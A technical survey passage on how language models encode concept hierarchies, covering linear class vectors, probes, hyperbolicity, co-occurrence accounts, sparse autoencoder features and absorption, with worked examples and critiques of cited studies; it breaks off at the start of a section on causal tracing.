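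Suppose that animal is (1, 0), mammal is (1, 1) and bird is (1, −1), and that the output vectors are (1, 1) for "dog", (1, −1) for "sparrow" and (0, 0) for "rock". Adding a vector to the hidden state then changes the three scores as follows:

| Vector added | "dog" | "sparrow" | "rock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| mammal (1, 1) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| mammal − bird (0, 2) | +2 | −2 | 0 |

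Mammal minus animal is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to animal. Animal minus mammal is (0, −1), which is not perpendicular to mammal because their dot product is −1. The test can therefore identify which class is the parent, at least when the geometry is this clean.

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates, however, and the model's behaviour does not settle which coordinates to use. Anyone can multiply all the output vectors by an invertible matrix and apply the inverse transpose to the hidden states, and every score stays the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues choose a transformation called whitening:

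$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mu)$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the original output vector of word $y$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of these vectors over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the vectors vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, parents were no longer perpendicular to the differences, so the result depends on the choice of inner product.

### Testing the prediction on WordNet

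Park and colleagues used the output vectors of Gemma 2B to estimate vectors for 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes from WordNet, and repeated the noun test on Llama 3 8B. For each class, they averaged the whitened vectors of its words, giving less weight to directions in which those words differed. When they fitted the vectors on 70% of each class's words, the dot product of a held-out word with its class's vector was generally about what the theory predicts, and for random words it was close to zero. Across the hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to zero.

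They also computed the effect of steering with the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". Adding it shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. The mammal–reptile shifts had a standard deviation of 1.2, so many individual pairs did move. This intervention is also weaker than it sounds, because at the last layer the shift is just a dot product of vectors that are already known. It is therefore identical for every prompt and gives no information about the layers that produce the hidden state.

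*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, challenged the perpendicularity result by applying the same code to five nonsense categories, each a list of around 100 unrelated objects, and to random output vectors from an untrained model. The right angles appeared in both cases. The critique explains this partly by noting that almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space as large as Gemma's. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02 in magnitude.

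That can't be the whole explanation. If parent and child were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference would be about −0.71, not zero. For the cosine to be zero, the child's vector has to include the parent's as a component. The estimation procedure can produce this overlap because every mammal word is also an animal word, so the two averages share words. For example, suppose a parent class has just two words, whose vectors $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length one, and a subclass contains only the first. The parent's average is $(a+b)/2$, the difference is $(a-b)/2$, and their dot product is zero whatever the words mean.

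In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. The most informative control breaks the overlap by estimating each class from its own random 70% of words, so that some of the words behind "mammal" are missing from the estimate for "animal". When Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words, the right angles then disappeared. With the real vectors they remained. Park and colleagues point out that even a cosine of −0.2 is far from trivial in so many dimensions, and it is about nine times the typical chance value. Sibling classes such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors, and this similarity vanished after shuffling. (They are perpendicular in the example above only because two dimensions leave no room for anything else. In three, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.5.)

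So the meanings of the words matter. But the control would also give this result if animal words simply cluster together, with mammal words in a tighter cluster inside, because the average of a tight cluster hardly depends on which words are sampled. Nested clusters are real structure, but they don't amount to a mechanism for reasoning about classes. Overlap between parent and child vectors also makes it harder for sparse autoencoders to separate "animal" from "mammal", and so harder to match individual features to ontology terms.

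### From output vectors to intermediate layers

Park and colleagues' method needs classes whose members are single vocabulary items, and their whitening step applies only to the final layer. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, wanted to include names like "Babe Ruth" and study intermediate layers. They assembled five hierarchies, covering locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, in which each item has exactly one parent. The largest has nearly 28,000 places at its lowest level, grouped under countries, regions and continents. For each of four models, they kept only the relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

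Linear Hierarchical Encoding uses an affine map from the hidden state at the last token of a child's name to the hidden state of its parent's name. In Llama 3.1 8B, the map goes from layer 12 to layer 21. The method computes the map from the model's derivatives on eight examples, as in a linear relational embedding. By default, each step of the hierarchy in each domain has its own map, such as one from cities to countries. A low-rank inverse of the map then carries each parent back to layer 12, which gives one direction per parent, such as "part of Japan". The method classifies Tokyo by picking the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with Tokyo's hidden state.

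Sakata and colleagues fit the maps on some branches of a hierarchy and test them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. The direction for a new parent is still an average over labelled children of that parent, so the test measures how well the map generalises. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent 75% of the time, averaged over domains, compared with 55% for a linear classifier, 40% for averaging the children's hidden states and 34% for a small neural network. When they shuffled the parents among the test items, accuracy fell below 2% in every model, so the directions do more than separate cities from countries.

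They also tested whether the directions change the output. In the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the "part of France" direction from the hidden state of "Paris" at every layer and added the "part of Germany" direction. The edit succeeded if "Germany" became more probable than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, 56% of edits succeeded, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. In 21% of cases, the edit also turned a correct answer about an item that belonged to neither parent into a wrong one.

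Decoding and steering often came apart. Each cell below gives accuracy first and successful edits second, on items shared by all four models:

| Model | Locations | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 63% | 90% / 65% | 69% / 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 65% | 75% / 53% | 53% / 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% / 55% | 81% / 35% | 62% / 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% / 55% | 80% / 12% | 58% / 12% |

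For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the parent category is easy to read from the hidden states, but shifting those states along the same direction rarely changes the model's answer. The model may use other directions, or a nonlinear mechanism that these edits miss.

Sakata and colleagues found the same split when they fitted a map in one domain and applied it in another. Accuracy often held up, but steering mostly failed. A single map for all domains and levels still decoded 66% of parents in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 36% of its edits succeeded. They conclude that each domain has its own subspace, with roughly 150 to 250 useful dimensions out of 4,096, and that these subspaces have a similar internal arrangement. To compare the arrangements, they measured how points in each domain form clusters and loops as the distance threshold grows. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains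 and 4.87 between a domain and a baseline of random vectors or ordinary text collections. A flat list of classes would have been a closer comparison.

A more demanding test is whether an edit to the direct parent also carries through to the ancestors above it. Moving Tokyo from Japan to France should change its region to Western Europe and its continent to Europe, while moving it to China should leave both the same. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, answers that should have stayed the same did so 85% of the time. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%.

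In those last figures, the continent changed twice as often as the country, which would be odd if the model worked its way up from country to continent. It makes more sense if the direction for France already has a European component, much as the mammal vector contains the animal vector in Park and colleagues' account. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the change passes through each ancestor in turn. Some of the chains they decoded are also incoherent. Their method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but, one level up, in Eastern Asia, and it classified the dolphin correctly as a cetacean but then as a fish.

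### Reading depth and distance

A tree can also be described by the depth of each node and the number of steps between each pair of nodes. If dog is one step from mammal and one level deeper, mammal must be its parent. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained probes for both quantities. In their main experiment, the prompt contains a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes, and the model has to write out the shortest path from one node to another. The probes therefore look for a structure the model has just read, whereas it learned WordNet's classes in training.

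Dawes and colleagues first compress the hidden states to the ten directions of greatest variance. The depth probe is a linear regression. The distance probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert Bx_i - Bx_j \rVert \approx \text{number of steps between nodes } i \text{ and } j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the compressed hidden states. No matrix can make this exact for most trees. Suppose mammal is one step from animal, dog and cat, which are all two steps from each other. Two points at distance 1 from mammal are 2 apart only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another.

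In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, both probes worked well on held-out examples, especially around layers 25 to 35, and they were more accurate when the model had solved the problem. The distance probe also worked on trees of three or four levels after training on trees of one or two, but the depth probe transferred poorly, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance depends on how two nodes compare locally, while depth needs a stable reference to the root.

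They then removed the six dimensions that the probes had identified, five for distance and one for depth, and had the model solve the problems again. Accuracy fell sharply, by roughly as much as when they removed the six directions of greatest variance in the model's written reasoning. But this test doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy very well, because the probes were restricted to ten high-variance directions. Removing six dimensions of that space was likely to lower accuracy whatever they encoded. Random six-dimensional subspaces of the same ten directions would be a fairer control than random subspaces of the full space.

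The results on real reasoning were weaker. Dawes and colleagues had a language model judge which steps depended on which in solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used its judgments as the correct graph. In the reasoning model, the best correlations were 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance, and the latter accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Removing the distance subspace lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace. In a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. On questions about common ancestors from the HiBench benchmark, removing the distance subspace made more correct answers wrong than removing a random one did, but it also corrected some wrong answers.

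### Tree-likeness without a reference tree

The methods so far all compare hidden states with a known hierarchy. Gromov hyperbolicity measures whether a set of distances resembles those in some tree, without specifying which. For any four points, there are three ways to split them into two pairs. Add up the two distances within the pairs for each split, and sort the sums so that $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le s_{(3)}$. The hyperbolicity of the four points is

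$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{(3)} - s_{(2)})$$

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. If dog and cat are two steps apart, sparrow and eagle are also two steps apart, and each mammal is four steps from each bird, the sums are 2 + 2 = 4, 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 8, so $\delta$ is 0. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so $\delta$ is 0.41.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied this measure to ten open models on mathematics, code, commonsense and truthfulness prompts. For every prompt and layer, they sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens and divided the result by the largest distance. Middle layers were the least tree-like, and the final layer was more tree-like than them in every model and domain. Training changed the results, whereas model size had little consistent effect.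 Code prompts were the least tree-like of the four kinds in Qwen2.5-7B but the most tree-like in the version specialised for code. The scale of the values is unclear, because the formula cannot give a value above 0.5 but the reported medians for middle layers are about 0.995, so these comparisons are safer to rely on than the values themselves.

Even a $\delta$ of zero would not link the model to an ontology. The measure ignores labels, so if dog and sparrow swapped places, $\delta$ would still be zero although the tree now grouped dog with eagle. Four points at equal distances from one another also score zero, as do four points on a straight line, because a chain is a tree. A model that arranged tokens purely by their position in the sentence could therefore score zero too. The points in this study are also the tokens of a single prompt, including punctuation and function words, rather than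 classes. Yang and colleagues warn against reading a low value as proof that the model stores a symbolic tree. A low value can at most suggest which layers to examine with a method that uses labels.

### What word co-occurrence explains

When animal words cluster in a model's vectors, the simplest explanation may be that they appear together in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often, after correcting for how common each word is. On average, this association falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. They then derive the resulting geometry for word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from its neighbours in text.

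Take four words, bird, fish, flower and tree, in that order. The two animals are two steps apart, as are the two plants, and each animal is four steps from each plant. Suppose the association is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 at two steps and 0.25 at four:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 1 & 0.5\\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of this table give the coordinates of the word vectors, and larger eigenvalues mean greater spread. The largest eigenvalue, 2, belongs to (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same entry for all four words. The eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 and separates animals from plants. The eigenvectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 0.5 and separate bird from fish and flower from tree, respectively. The broad division therefore has a greater spread than the finer ones. Nava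 and Wyart prove that this order holds in any complete binary tree as long as the association is positive and falls with distance.

They checked the prediction on thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet. In both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, the main directions of variation matched the theory much better than a shuffled baseline did, and whitening made little difference. They also ran Park and colleagues' test, with the same independent 70% samples, on artificial vectors built only from the exponential formula. Parents were again nearly perpendicular to the child-minus-parent differences. The right angles that remained under Park and colleagues' best control therefore do not require any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

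Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to the model but does not arise because it is useful. The first claim seems right, but the second goes further than their evidence. A language model learns to predict text, which it cannot do well without learning which words occur together, so the statistical and functional accounts may describe the same process. Explaining where a structure comes from also doesn't show that the model makes no use of it. The finding does undermine the inference from hierarchical geometry to conceptual knowledge, if that means knowing that whatever is true of all animals is true of mammals, because word2vec has much the same geometry and does no such reasoning.

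The explanation is also limited because Nava and Wyart leave out ambiguous words and have no theory of how training a transformer would produce the pattern. Co-occurrence in the training text cannot explain Dawes and colleagues' trees, whose node numbers the prompt assigns at random. It is unclear how much co-occurrence explains the results of Sakata and colleagues' edits inside the network, which change answers about places such as Tiberias. Those edits are better evidence that a model uses its representations than any angle between output vectors, but showing that it relies on the class itself takes more specific tests of class membership.

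Atypical members of a class are a better test than typical ones of whether a model's vectors encode the taxonomy or only the associations between words. Dolphins are mammals, but they probably appear in text more often alongside fish than alongside most mammals. If the vectors reflected only association, "dolphin" should lie on the fish side, as it did in Sakata and colleagues' decoding of Llama 3.1 8B. One animal is weak evidence, but a large set of such cases, with words matched for frequency, would show whether the geometry follows the taxonomy even when word associations point elsewhere.

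## Matching individual features to ontology terms

With probes and class vectors, researchers choose a category, such as "city", and look for a direction that fits it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then look for an ontology term that describes each one.

### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

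An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from that list. *C2R* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The function $\phi$ sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. If the dictionary has directions for cities and for Dutch things, the activation at "Amsterdam" might be 3 × city + 2 × Dutch, plus a few other features and a small error.

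Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where $S(f)$ measures how much of the dictionary is in use, for example the number of active features or the sum of their strengths. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation from a little of everything, and no single feature would need to mean anything. Some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ strongest features. Nothing in training refers to cities or to any ontology, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

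### Finding the property that fits a feature

One way to match a feature to an ontology term is to run the model on text about many entities, record which of them activate the feature, and use the entities' triples to find the property, or combination of properties, that best predicts activation. Precision ($P$) is the share of entities with the property that activate the feature, and recall ($R$) is the share of activating entities that have the property. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$.

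Suppose 50 out of 200 entities activate a feature:

| Candidate description | Entities it fits | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| settlement | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| city | 60 | 45 | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |
| city in the Netherlands | 42 | 40 | 95% | 80% | 0.87 |
| settlement in the Netherlands | 50 | 45 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |

The best description here combines a class with a country, so no single ontology term matches the feature. Plain accuracy would be a poor score for this search because a description that matches no entities still correctly classifies the 150 inactive ones, which gives it 75% accuracy.

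d'Aquin and Klochko (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations*, automate the search with shallow decision trees, which are short sequences of conditions on graph properties. For each unit they take the 20 inputs with the highest activation and the 20 with the lowest, and collect the properties of the corresponding entities up to two steps away in the graph. They then grow a tree that separates the two groups. Since the groups are equally large, guessing gets 50%, and they use the tree's accuracy rather than F1 as the measure of how interpretable the unit is.

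Their language example uses DBpedia as the graph and DistilBERT, a small model that they fine-tuned on painters' biographies to predict whether a major museum exhibits the painter's work. One unit mainly picked out socialist realists, with 92.5% accuracy, and another separated Italian from Spanish painters with 95% accuracy. Both units came from a self-organising map, a clustering method, rather than an SAE.

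The SAE scores come from a materials science study of MEGNet, a neural network that predicts the energy released or absorbed when a material forms. D'Aquin and Klochko matched its units to a graph of materials and chemical elements. They allowed each tree one condition and averaged the accuracy of the 16 best units in each of seven layers. The averages were 78–84% for SAE features, 78–87% for the map's units and 74–81% for the network's own neurons.

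These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline of shuffled labels. If the graph had 100 unrelated yes-or-no properties, each true of half the materials, the best one would usually classify at least 28 of the 40 examples (70%) correctly by luck. Picking the 16 best units raises the chance level further, and the SAE has three times as many units to pick from as the layer has neurons. The painter scores equal 37 and 38 out of 40, which suggests that the trees were scored on the same examples used to grow them. The method seems sound, but it needs held-out entities. SAE features beat neurons by about five points at most, which is weak evidence that they match the graph better.

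It takes less work to skip the entities and compare words. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from short descriptions of each feature, which a language model writes after seeing the text that activates it. They link a feature to a concept if its description is similar enough to the concept's name. In Gemma 2 2B, a search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of the automatic descriptions.

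*AlignSAE* (2025) avoids the search by assigning terms to features in advance. After ordinary training, a second phase uses labelled examples to reserve one feature for each concept in an ontology, such as the relation "birth city", and leaves the rest free. The reserved features have the same weakness as a probe, since the labelled examples helped to create them.

### Building a graph from the features

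The features can also serve as the nodes of a new graph. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) builds one from the features that were active while a Gemma 2 model processed a biology textbook. It uses ready-made SAEs for layers 20 and 21, each with about 65,000 features.

Most active features have little to do with biology, so Winnicki and colleagues filtered them first. They compared activations on the biology book with those on a history and a geology textbook. They then shortlisted up to 30,000 features that were common enough in the biology text, more typical of it than of the other two, or concentrated in particular chapters. A language model judged from example sentences whether each feature's supposed concept was visible, whether it belonged to biology, and whether it fitted biology better than the comparison texts.

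To connect the remaining features, they recorded which ones were active in each sentence. The weight of the edge between features $a$ and $b$ is

$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa} + C_{bb} - C_{ab}}$$

where $C_{ab}$ is the number of sentences with both features and $C_{aa}$ the number with $a$. If a photosynthesis feature is active in 50 sentences, a chloroplast feature in 40 and both in 30, the weight is 30/60 = 0.5. Only each feature's strongest edges stay in the graph. In the sentence-level graph, 87% of the total edge weight joined features from the same chapter. That is partly built in, because a sentence belongs to one chapter and the filter favoured features concentrated in particular chapters.

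A separate graph links features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It relies on a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict how the residual stream changes from one layer to the next. Each unit $k$ of the transcoder reads one direction and writes another. For a given sentence, the edge from $a$ to $b$ has the weight

$$F_{ab} = \sum_i \sum_k g_{i,a}\; A_{a,k}\; t_{i,k}\; G_{b,k}\; g_{i,b}$$

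At token $i$, $g_{i,a}$ and $g_{i,b}$ are 1 if the features are active and 0 otherwise, and $t_{i,k}$ is the strength of the transcoder unit. $A_{a,k}$ measures how well feature $a$ matches what the unit reads, and $G_{b,k}$ how well feature $b$ matches what it writes, with negative values set to zero. An edge therefore needs an active source, an active target and an active unit that could connect them. Winnicki and colleagues say that an edge is not a literal claim about unique causes inside the model. They did not test whether removing a source feature makes its target disappear. All the terms belong to one token, so the graph cannot represent a fact moving from "Amsterdam" to a later position.

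A language model labels the edges. For co-occurrence edges, it compares sentences in which both features are active with sentences in which only one is, then proposes a short relation phrase, or uses a cautious label if the evidence is weak. This comparison can show, for example, that an edge between "yellow" and "national parks" reflects a place name rather than a colour, because the shared sentences are mostly about Yellowstone. For edges between layers, the model is given the sentences with the largest $F_{ab}$ and must propose a directed relation.

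The resulting graph resembles a knowledge graph, except that its nodes are features instead of entities and its edges summarise feature activity while the model reads one textbook. An edge between "photosynthesis" and "chloroplast" could get the right label because the model is reading a sentence that states the relation, even if it had not learned the relation before. Winnicki and colleagues give examples of the labels but do not score them against a reference graph.

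### Comparing ontology terms through their features

Researchers can describe an ontology term by the whole set of features it activates, instead of naming features one by one. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for ontologies about academic conferences, which separately define overlapping classes such as "Author". They turned each class into an English text, ran it through Gemma 2 2B and collected the active features.

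Many of those features respond to English wording rather than the meaning of the class. To remove them, O'Reilly and colleagues translated the text into French or Chinese, kept only the features that were active in both languages, and averaged their strengths. They then measured how similar each pair of classes was, and how well that similarity correlated with a reference list of 174 matching pairs. These are the correlations averaged over layers:

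| Text for each class | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The surviving features are not recognisable as ontology concepts. For "Author", three remained after combining English and Chinese, and their automatic descriptions mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". The descriptions may be wrong, or the features may have little to do with authors. Translation may also not be essential, since keeping only features shared by two English paraphrases might remove much of the same noise.

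Features that are active on almost any text are a further problem, because they survive translation. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, deal with them by weighting each feature by its rarity. They wanted to match terms between independently built systems, including knowledge graphs, ontologies, programs and formal mathematics, without training on any matched pairs. A model reads each term along with some context from its own system, such as instances of a class, and an SAE encodes the hidden states at the term's tokens. Yang and colleagues average the results and multiply each feature's strength by

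$$\text{idf}_f = \max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_f}\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of terms and $n_f$ the number that activate feature $f$. Out of 1,000 terms, a feature active on 999 gets weight 0, and one active on nine gets $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. They then rank the candidates by cosine similarity.

The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B with an SAE of 131,072 features, about 114 of which are active at a time. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, where a correct match counts as 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second, and so on.

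| Task | Hidden states | Features, unweighted | Features, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL to DBpedia classes | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| YAGO to Wikidata classes | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Cancer thesaurus to disease ontology | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.817 |
| Chinese to English conference terms | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 |

Without the weighting, the features usually performed worse than the hidden states they came from. One feature, labelled "mathematical or programming notation" and active on 99% of ordinary text, was among the five largest contributors in 99% of the correct matches that Yang and colleagues analysed. The learned features also mattered, since a random dictionary with the same weighting scored below the hidden states on every task. But subtracting the average hidden state and removing the strongest common direction raised the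 Chinese score to 0.760 without any SAE, so much of the gain on such terms comes from discarding what all the vectors share.

The SAE's distinctive contribution is that it lets researchers break each match down into features. When NELL's "trainstation" matched DBpedia's "RailwayStation", two features for railroads and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity. Researchers can trace errors in the same way. For example, the Chinese term for "has first name" was matched with "has name" because a feature for variable names in programming code dominated both terms.

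This aligns one graph with another, using a language model's features as the common vocabulary. It is good evidence that rare features often correspond to classes in ontologies. But finding equivalent terms does not require a hierarchy, so it does not show whether the features for "city" and "settlement" are related in the same way as the classes.

### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty causes a systematic problem with subclasses in SAEs. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with no general feature for punctuation. If "city" splits into "Dutch city", "Chilean city" and so on, each feature predicts the class "city" with high precision but low recall, so no single feature matches the ontology term, though a union of them might.

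In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead.

A two-dimensional example shows why training favours this. Suppose a village has the activation (1, 0), where the first coordinate means "settlement", and a city has (1, 1), where the second means "city rather than another settlement". Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly:

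| Dictionary | Active for a village | Active for a city | Sum of strengths for a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| settlement (1, 0) and city-specific (0, 1) | settlement: 1 | settlement: 1, city-specific: 1 | 2 |
| settlement (1, 0) and city (0.71, 0.71) | settlement: 1 | city: 1.41 | 1.41 |

The dictionary in the lower row has absorbed "settlement" into "city". It uses one feature for a city instead of two, which lowers its penalty without changing its reconstruction error. The encoder can easily produce this pattern by computing the settlement feature as the first coordinate minus the second, which is 1 for a village and 0 for a city. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) credits the general proof to Chanin and colleagues and reports that their mean absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity.

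After absorption, the active features no longer follow the inference rule for subclasses, by which Amsterdam is a settlement because it is a city. A method that reads classes from these features yields (Amsterdam, instance of, city) but not (Amsterdam, instance of, settlement). Absorption also leaves the settlement feature active only on settlements that are not cities, so the property search would correctly describe it as "settlement and not city", which does not match the ontology's settlement class.

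The error comes from the SAE, not the model. The city's activation is still (1, 1), so a probe along (1, 0) would detect "settlement" as strongly in the city as in the village. Adding every superclass that the ontology implies could repair the output, but the hierarchy would then come from the ontology and provide no evidence about the model.

A strong enough penalty can also remove the subclasses. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear, in which $k$ members are active together and each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. One shared feature in place of $k$ separate ones saves $k-1$ penalties of size $\lambda$ but adds a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

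$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two members with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. On artificial data, the switch happened within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although here the parent remains and the children disappear.

### Testing whether features form a hierarchy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of features. For a parent "bird" and a child "chicken", they are:

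| Requirement | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature corresponds to a concept people understand |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "Chicken" is more specific than "bird" |
| Sibling similarity | The children of "bird" resemble one another |
| Activation implication | When "chicken" is active, so is "bird" |
| Activation dominance | "Bird" is usually at least as strong as "chicken" |
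| Frequent refinement | When "bird" is active, one of its children often is too |
| Conditional correlation | "Bird" gets stronger as its active children do |

They tested SAEs on image activations, not text, from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, from DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, and from the image positions in Gemma 4 E2B. Each SAE had about 6,100 features. For all but one design, they built the hierarchy afterwards by drawing an edge from parent to child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's activations, weighted by strength.

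An ordinary SAE did fairly well on the static requirements. On CLIP, about a third of its features fitted into a hierarchy, children were usually more specific than parents, and siblings were similar. Activation strengths were less consistent. In many groups, the parent's activation weakened as its children's grew stronger, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Their graphs cannot show how common complete absorption is, because a parent that is inactive on many of its child's inputs fails the 90% condition, so the graph has no edge between the two.

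Most of the hierarchies also had only two levels. Some groupings followed words rather than kinds of things. On CLIP, swimming pools and billiard tables, which an ontology would keep apart, both fell under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions.

### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Several designs try to prevent these problems during training. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the activation at several levels of detail at once. One version uses nested subsets of the dictionary, so that the smallest subset has to learn broad features. Another varies how many features may be active. In Grandien and colleagues' tests, this second version had the deepest hierarchy, with 1,147 features at the third level or below on CLIP, and its parents and children were active together more often, but soft absorption remained. A different design, based on matching pursuit, picks features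 one at a time to explain what is left of the activation. It had the lowest reconstruction error of the six designs on CLIP but produced no hierarchy there, so good reconstruction does not indicate that the features resemble an ontology.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, go furthest by building the hierarchy into the SAE itself. They build on Park and colleagues' finding that a subclass vector is its parent's vector plus a difference. Each general feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 more specific features. This small SAE runs only when the general feature is active, and it contributes at most one specific feature. The architecture therefore guarantees the inference rule, because "city" cannot be active without its parent.

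On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features. It also showed less absorption in a test of identifying a word's first letter. An English sentence and its French translation shared nearly four of their eight strongest features in the hierarchical SAE, but only about three in the standard one, so the hierarchical SAE had slightly fewer duplicate features for different languages. One general feature responded to marriage, and the specific features under it responded to divorce, engagement and weddings.

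Grandien and colleagues found the opposite when they trained the same design on images. Child features were active only when their parents were, as the design requires, but in almost every pair the child was no more specific than the parent. Many children had no recognisable meaning. One parent covered kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either.

The two results do not directly contradict each other. The image version had 361 general features and the largest text version had about 16,000, and the design may suit text better. But Muchane and colleagues support the claim of a meaningful hierarchy mainly with examples, and their absorption test concerns spelling rather than classes. Their marriage example is not subsumption, because a divorce is related to marriage but is not a kind of marriage. The design guarantees that parent and child are active together,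 which is necessary for a class hierarchy but not sufficient. Scoring the text features against WordNet with Grandien and colleagues' measures of abstractness and sibling similarity would show how many child features are real subclasses of their parents.

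## How a relation is resolved from layer to layer

To complete "The country of Amsterdam is", a model has to combine information from "country" and "Amsterdam" at the recall position, here the word "is". The standard account has three steps. First, MLPs in the early and middle layers add information about the city to the hidden state at the last token of "Amsterdam". Attention then carries the relation to the recall position. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract "Netherlands" from Amsterdam's hidden state. Researchers developed this account in 2022 and 2023 by studying GPT-2 and GPT-J, and later work has found each step to be more complicated.

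Most of the experiments used prompts with the subject first, such as "Amsterdam is in the country of". The hidden state at "Amsterdam" cannot depend on the relation in those prompts, but it can in "The country of Amsterdam is".

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model gets the ordinary prompt and researchers save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run has the same noise, but they restore one hidden state to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is the amount of probability that returns to the answer $o$:

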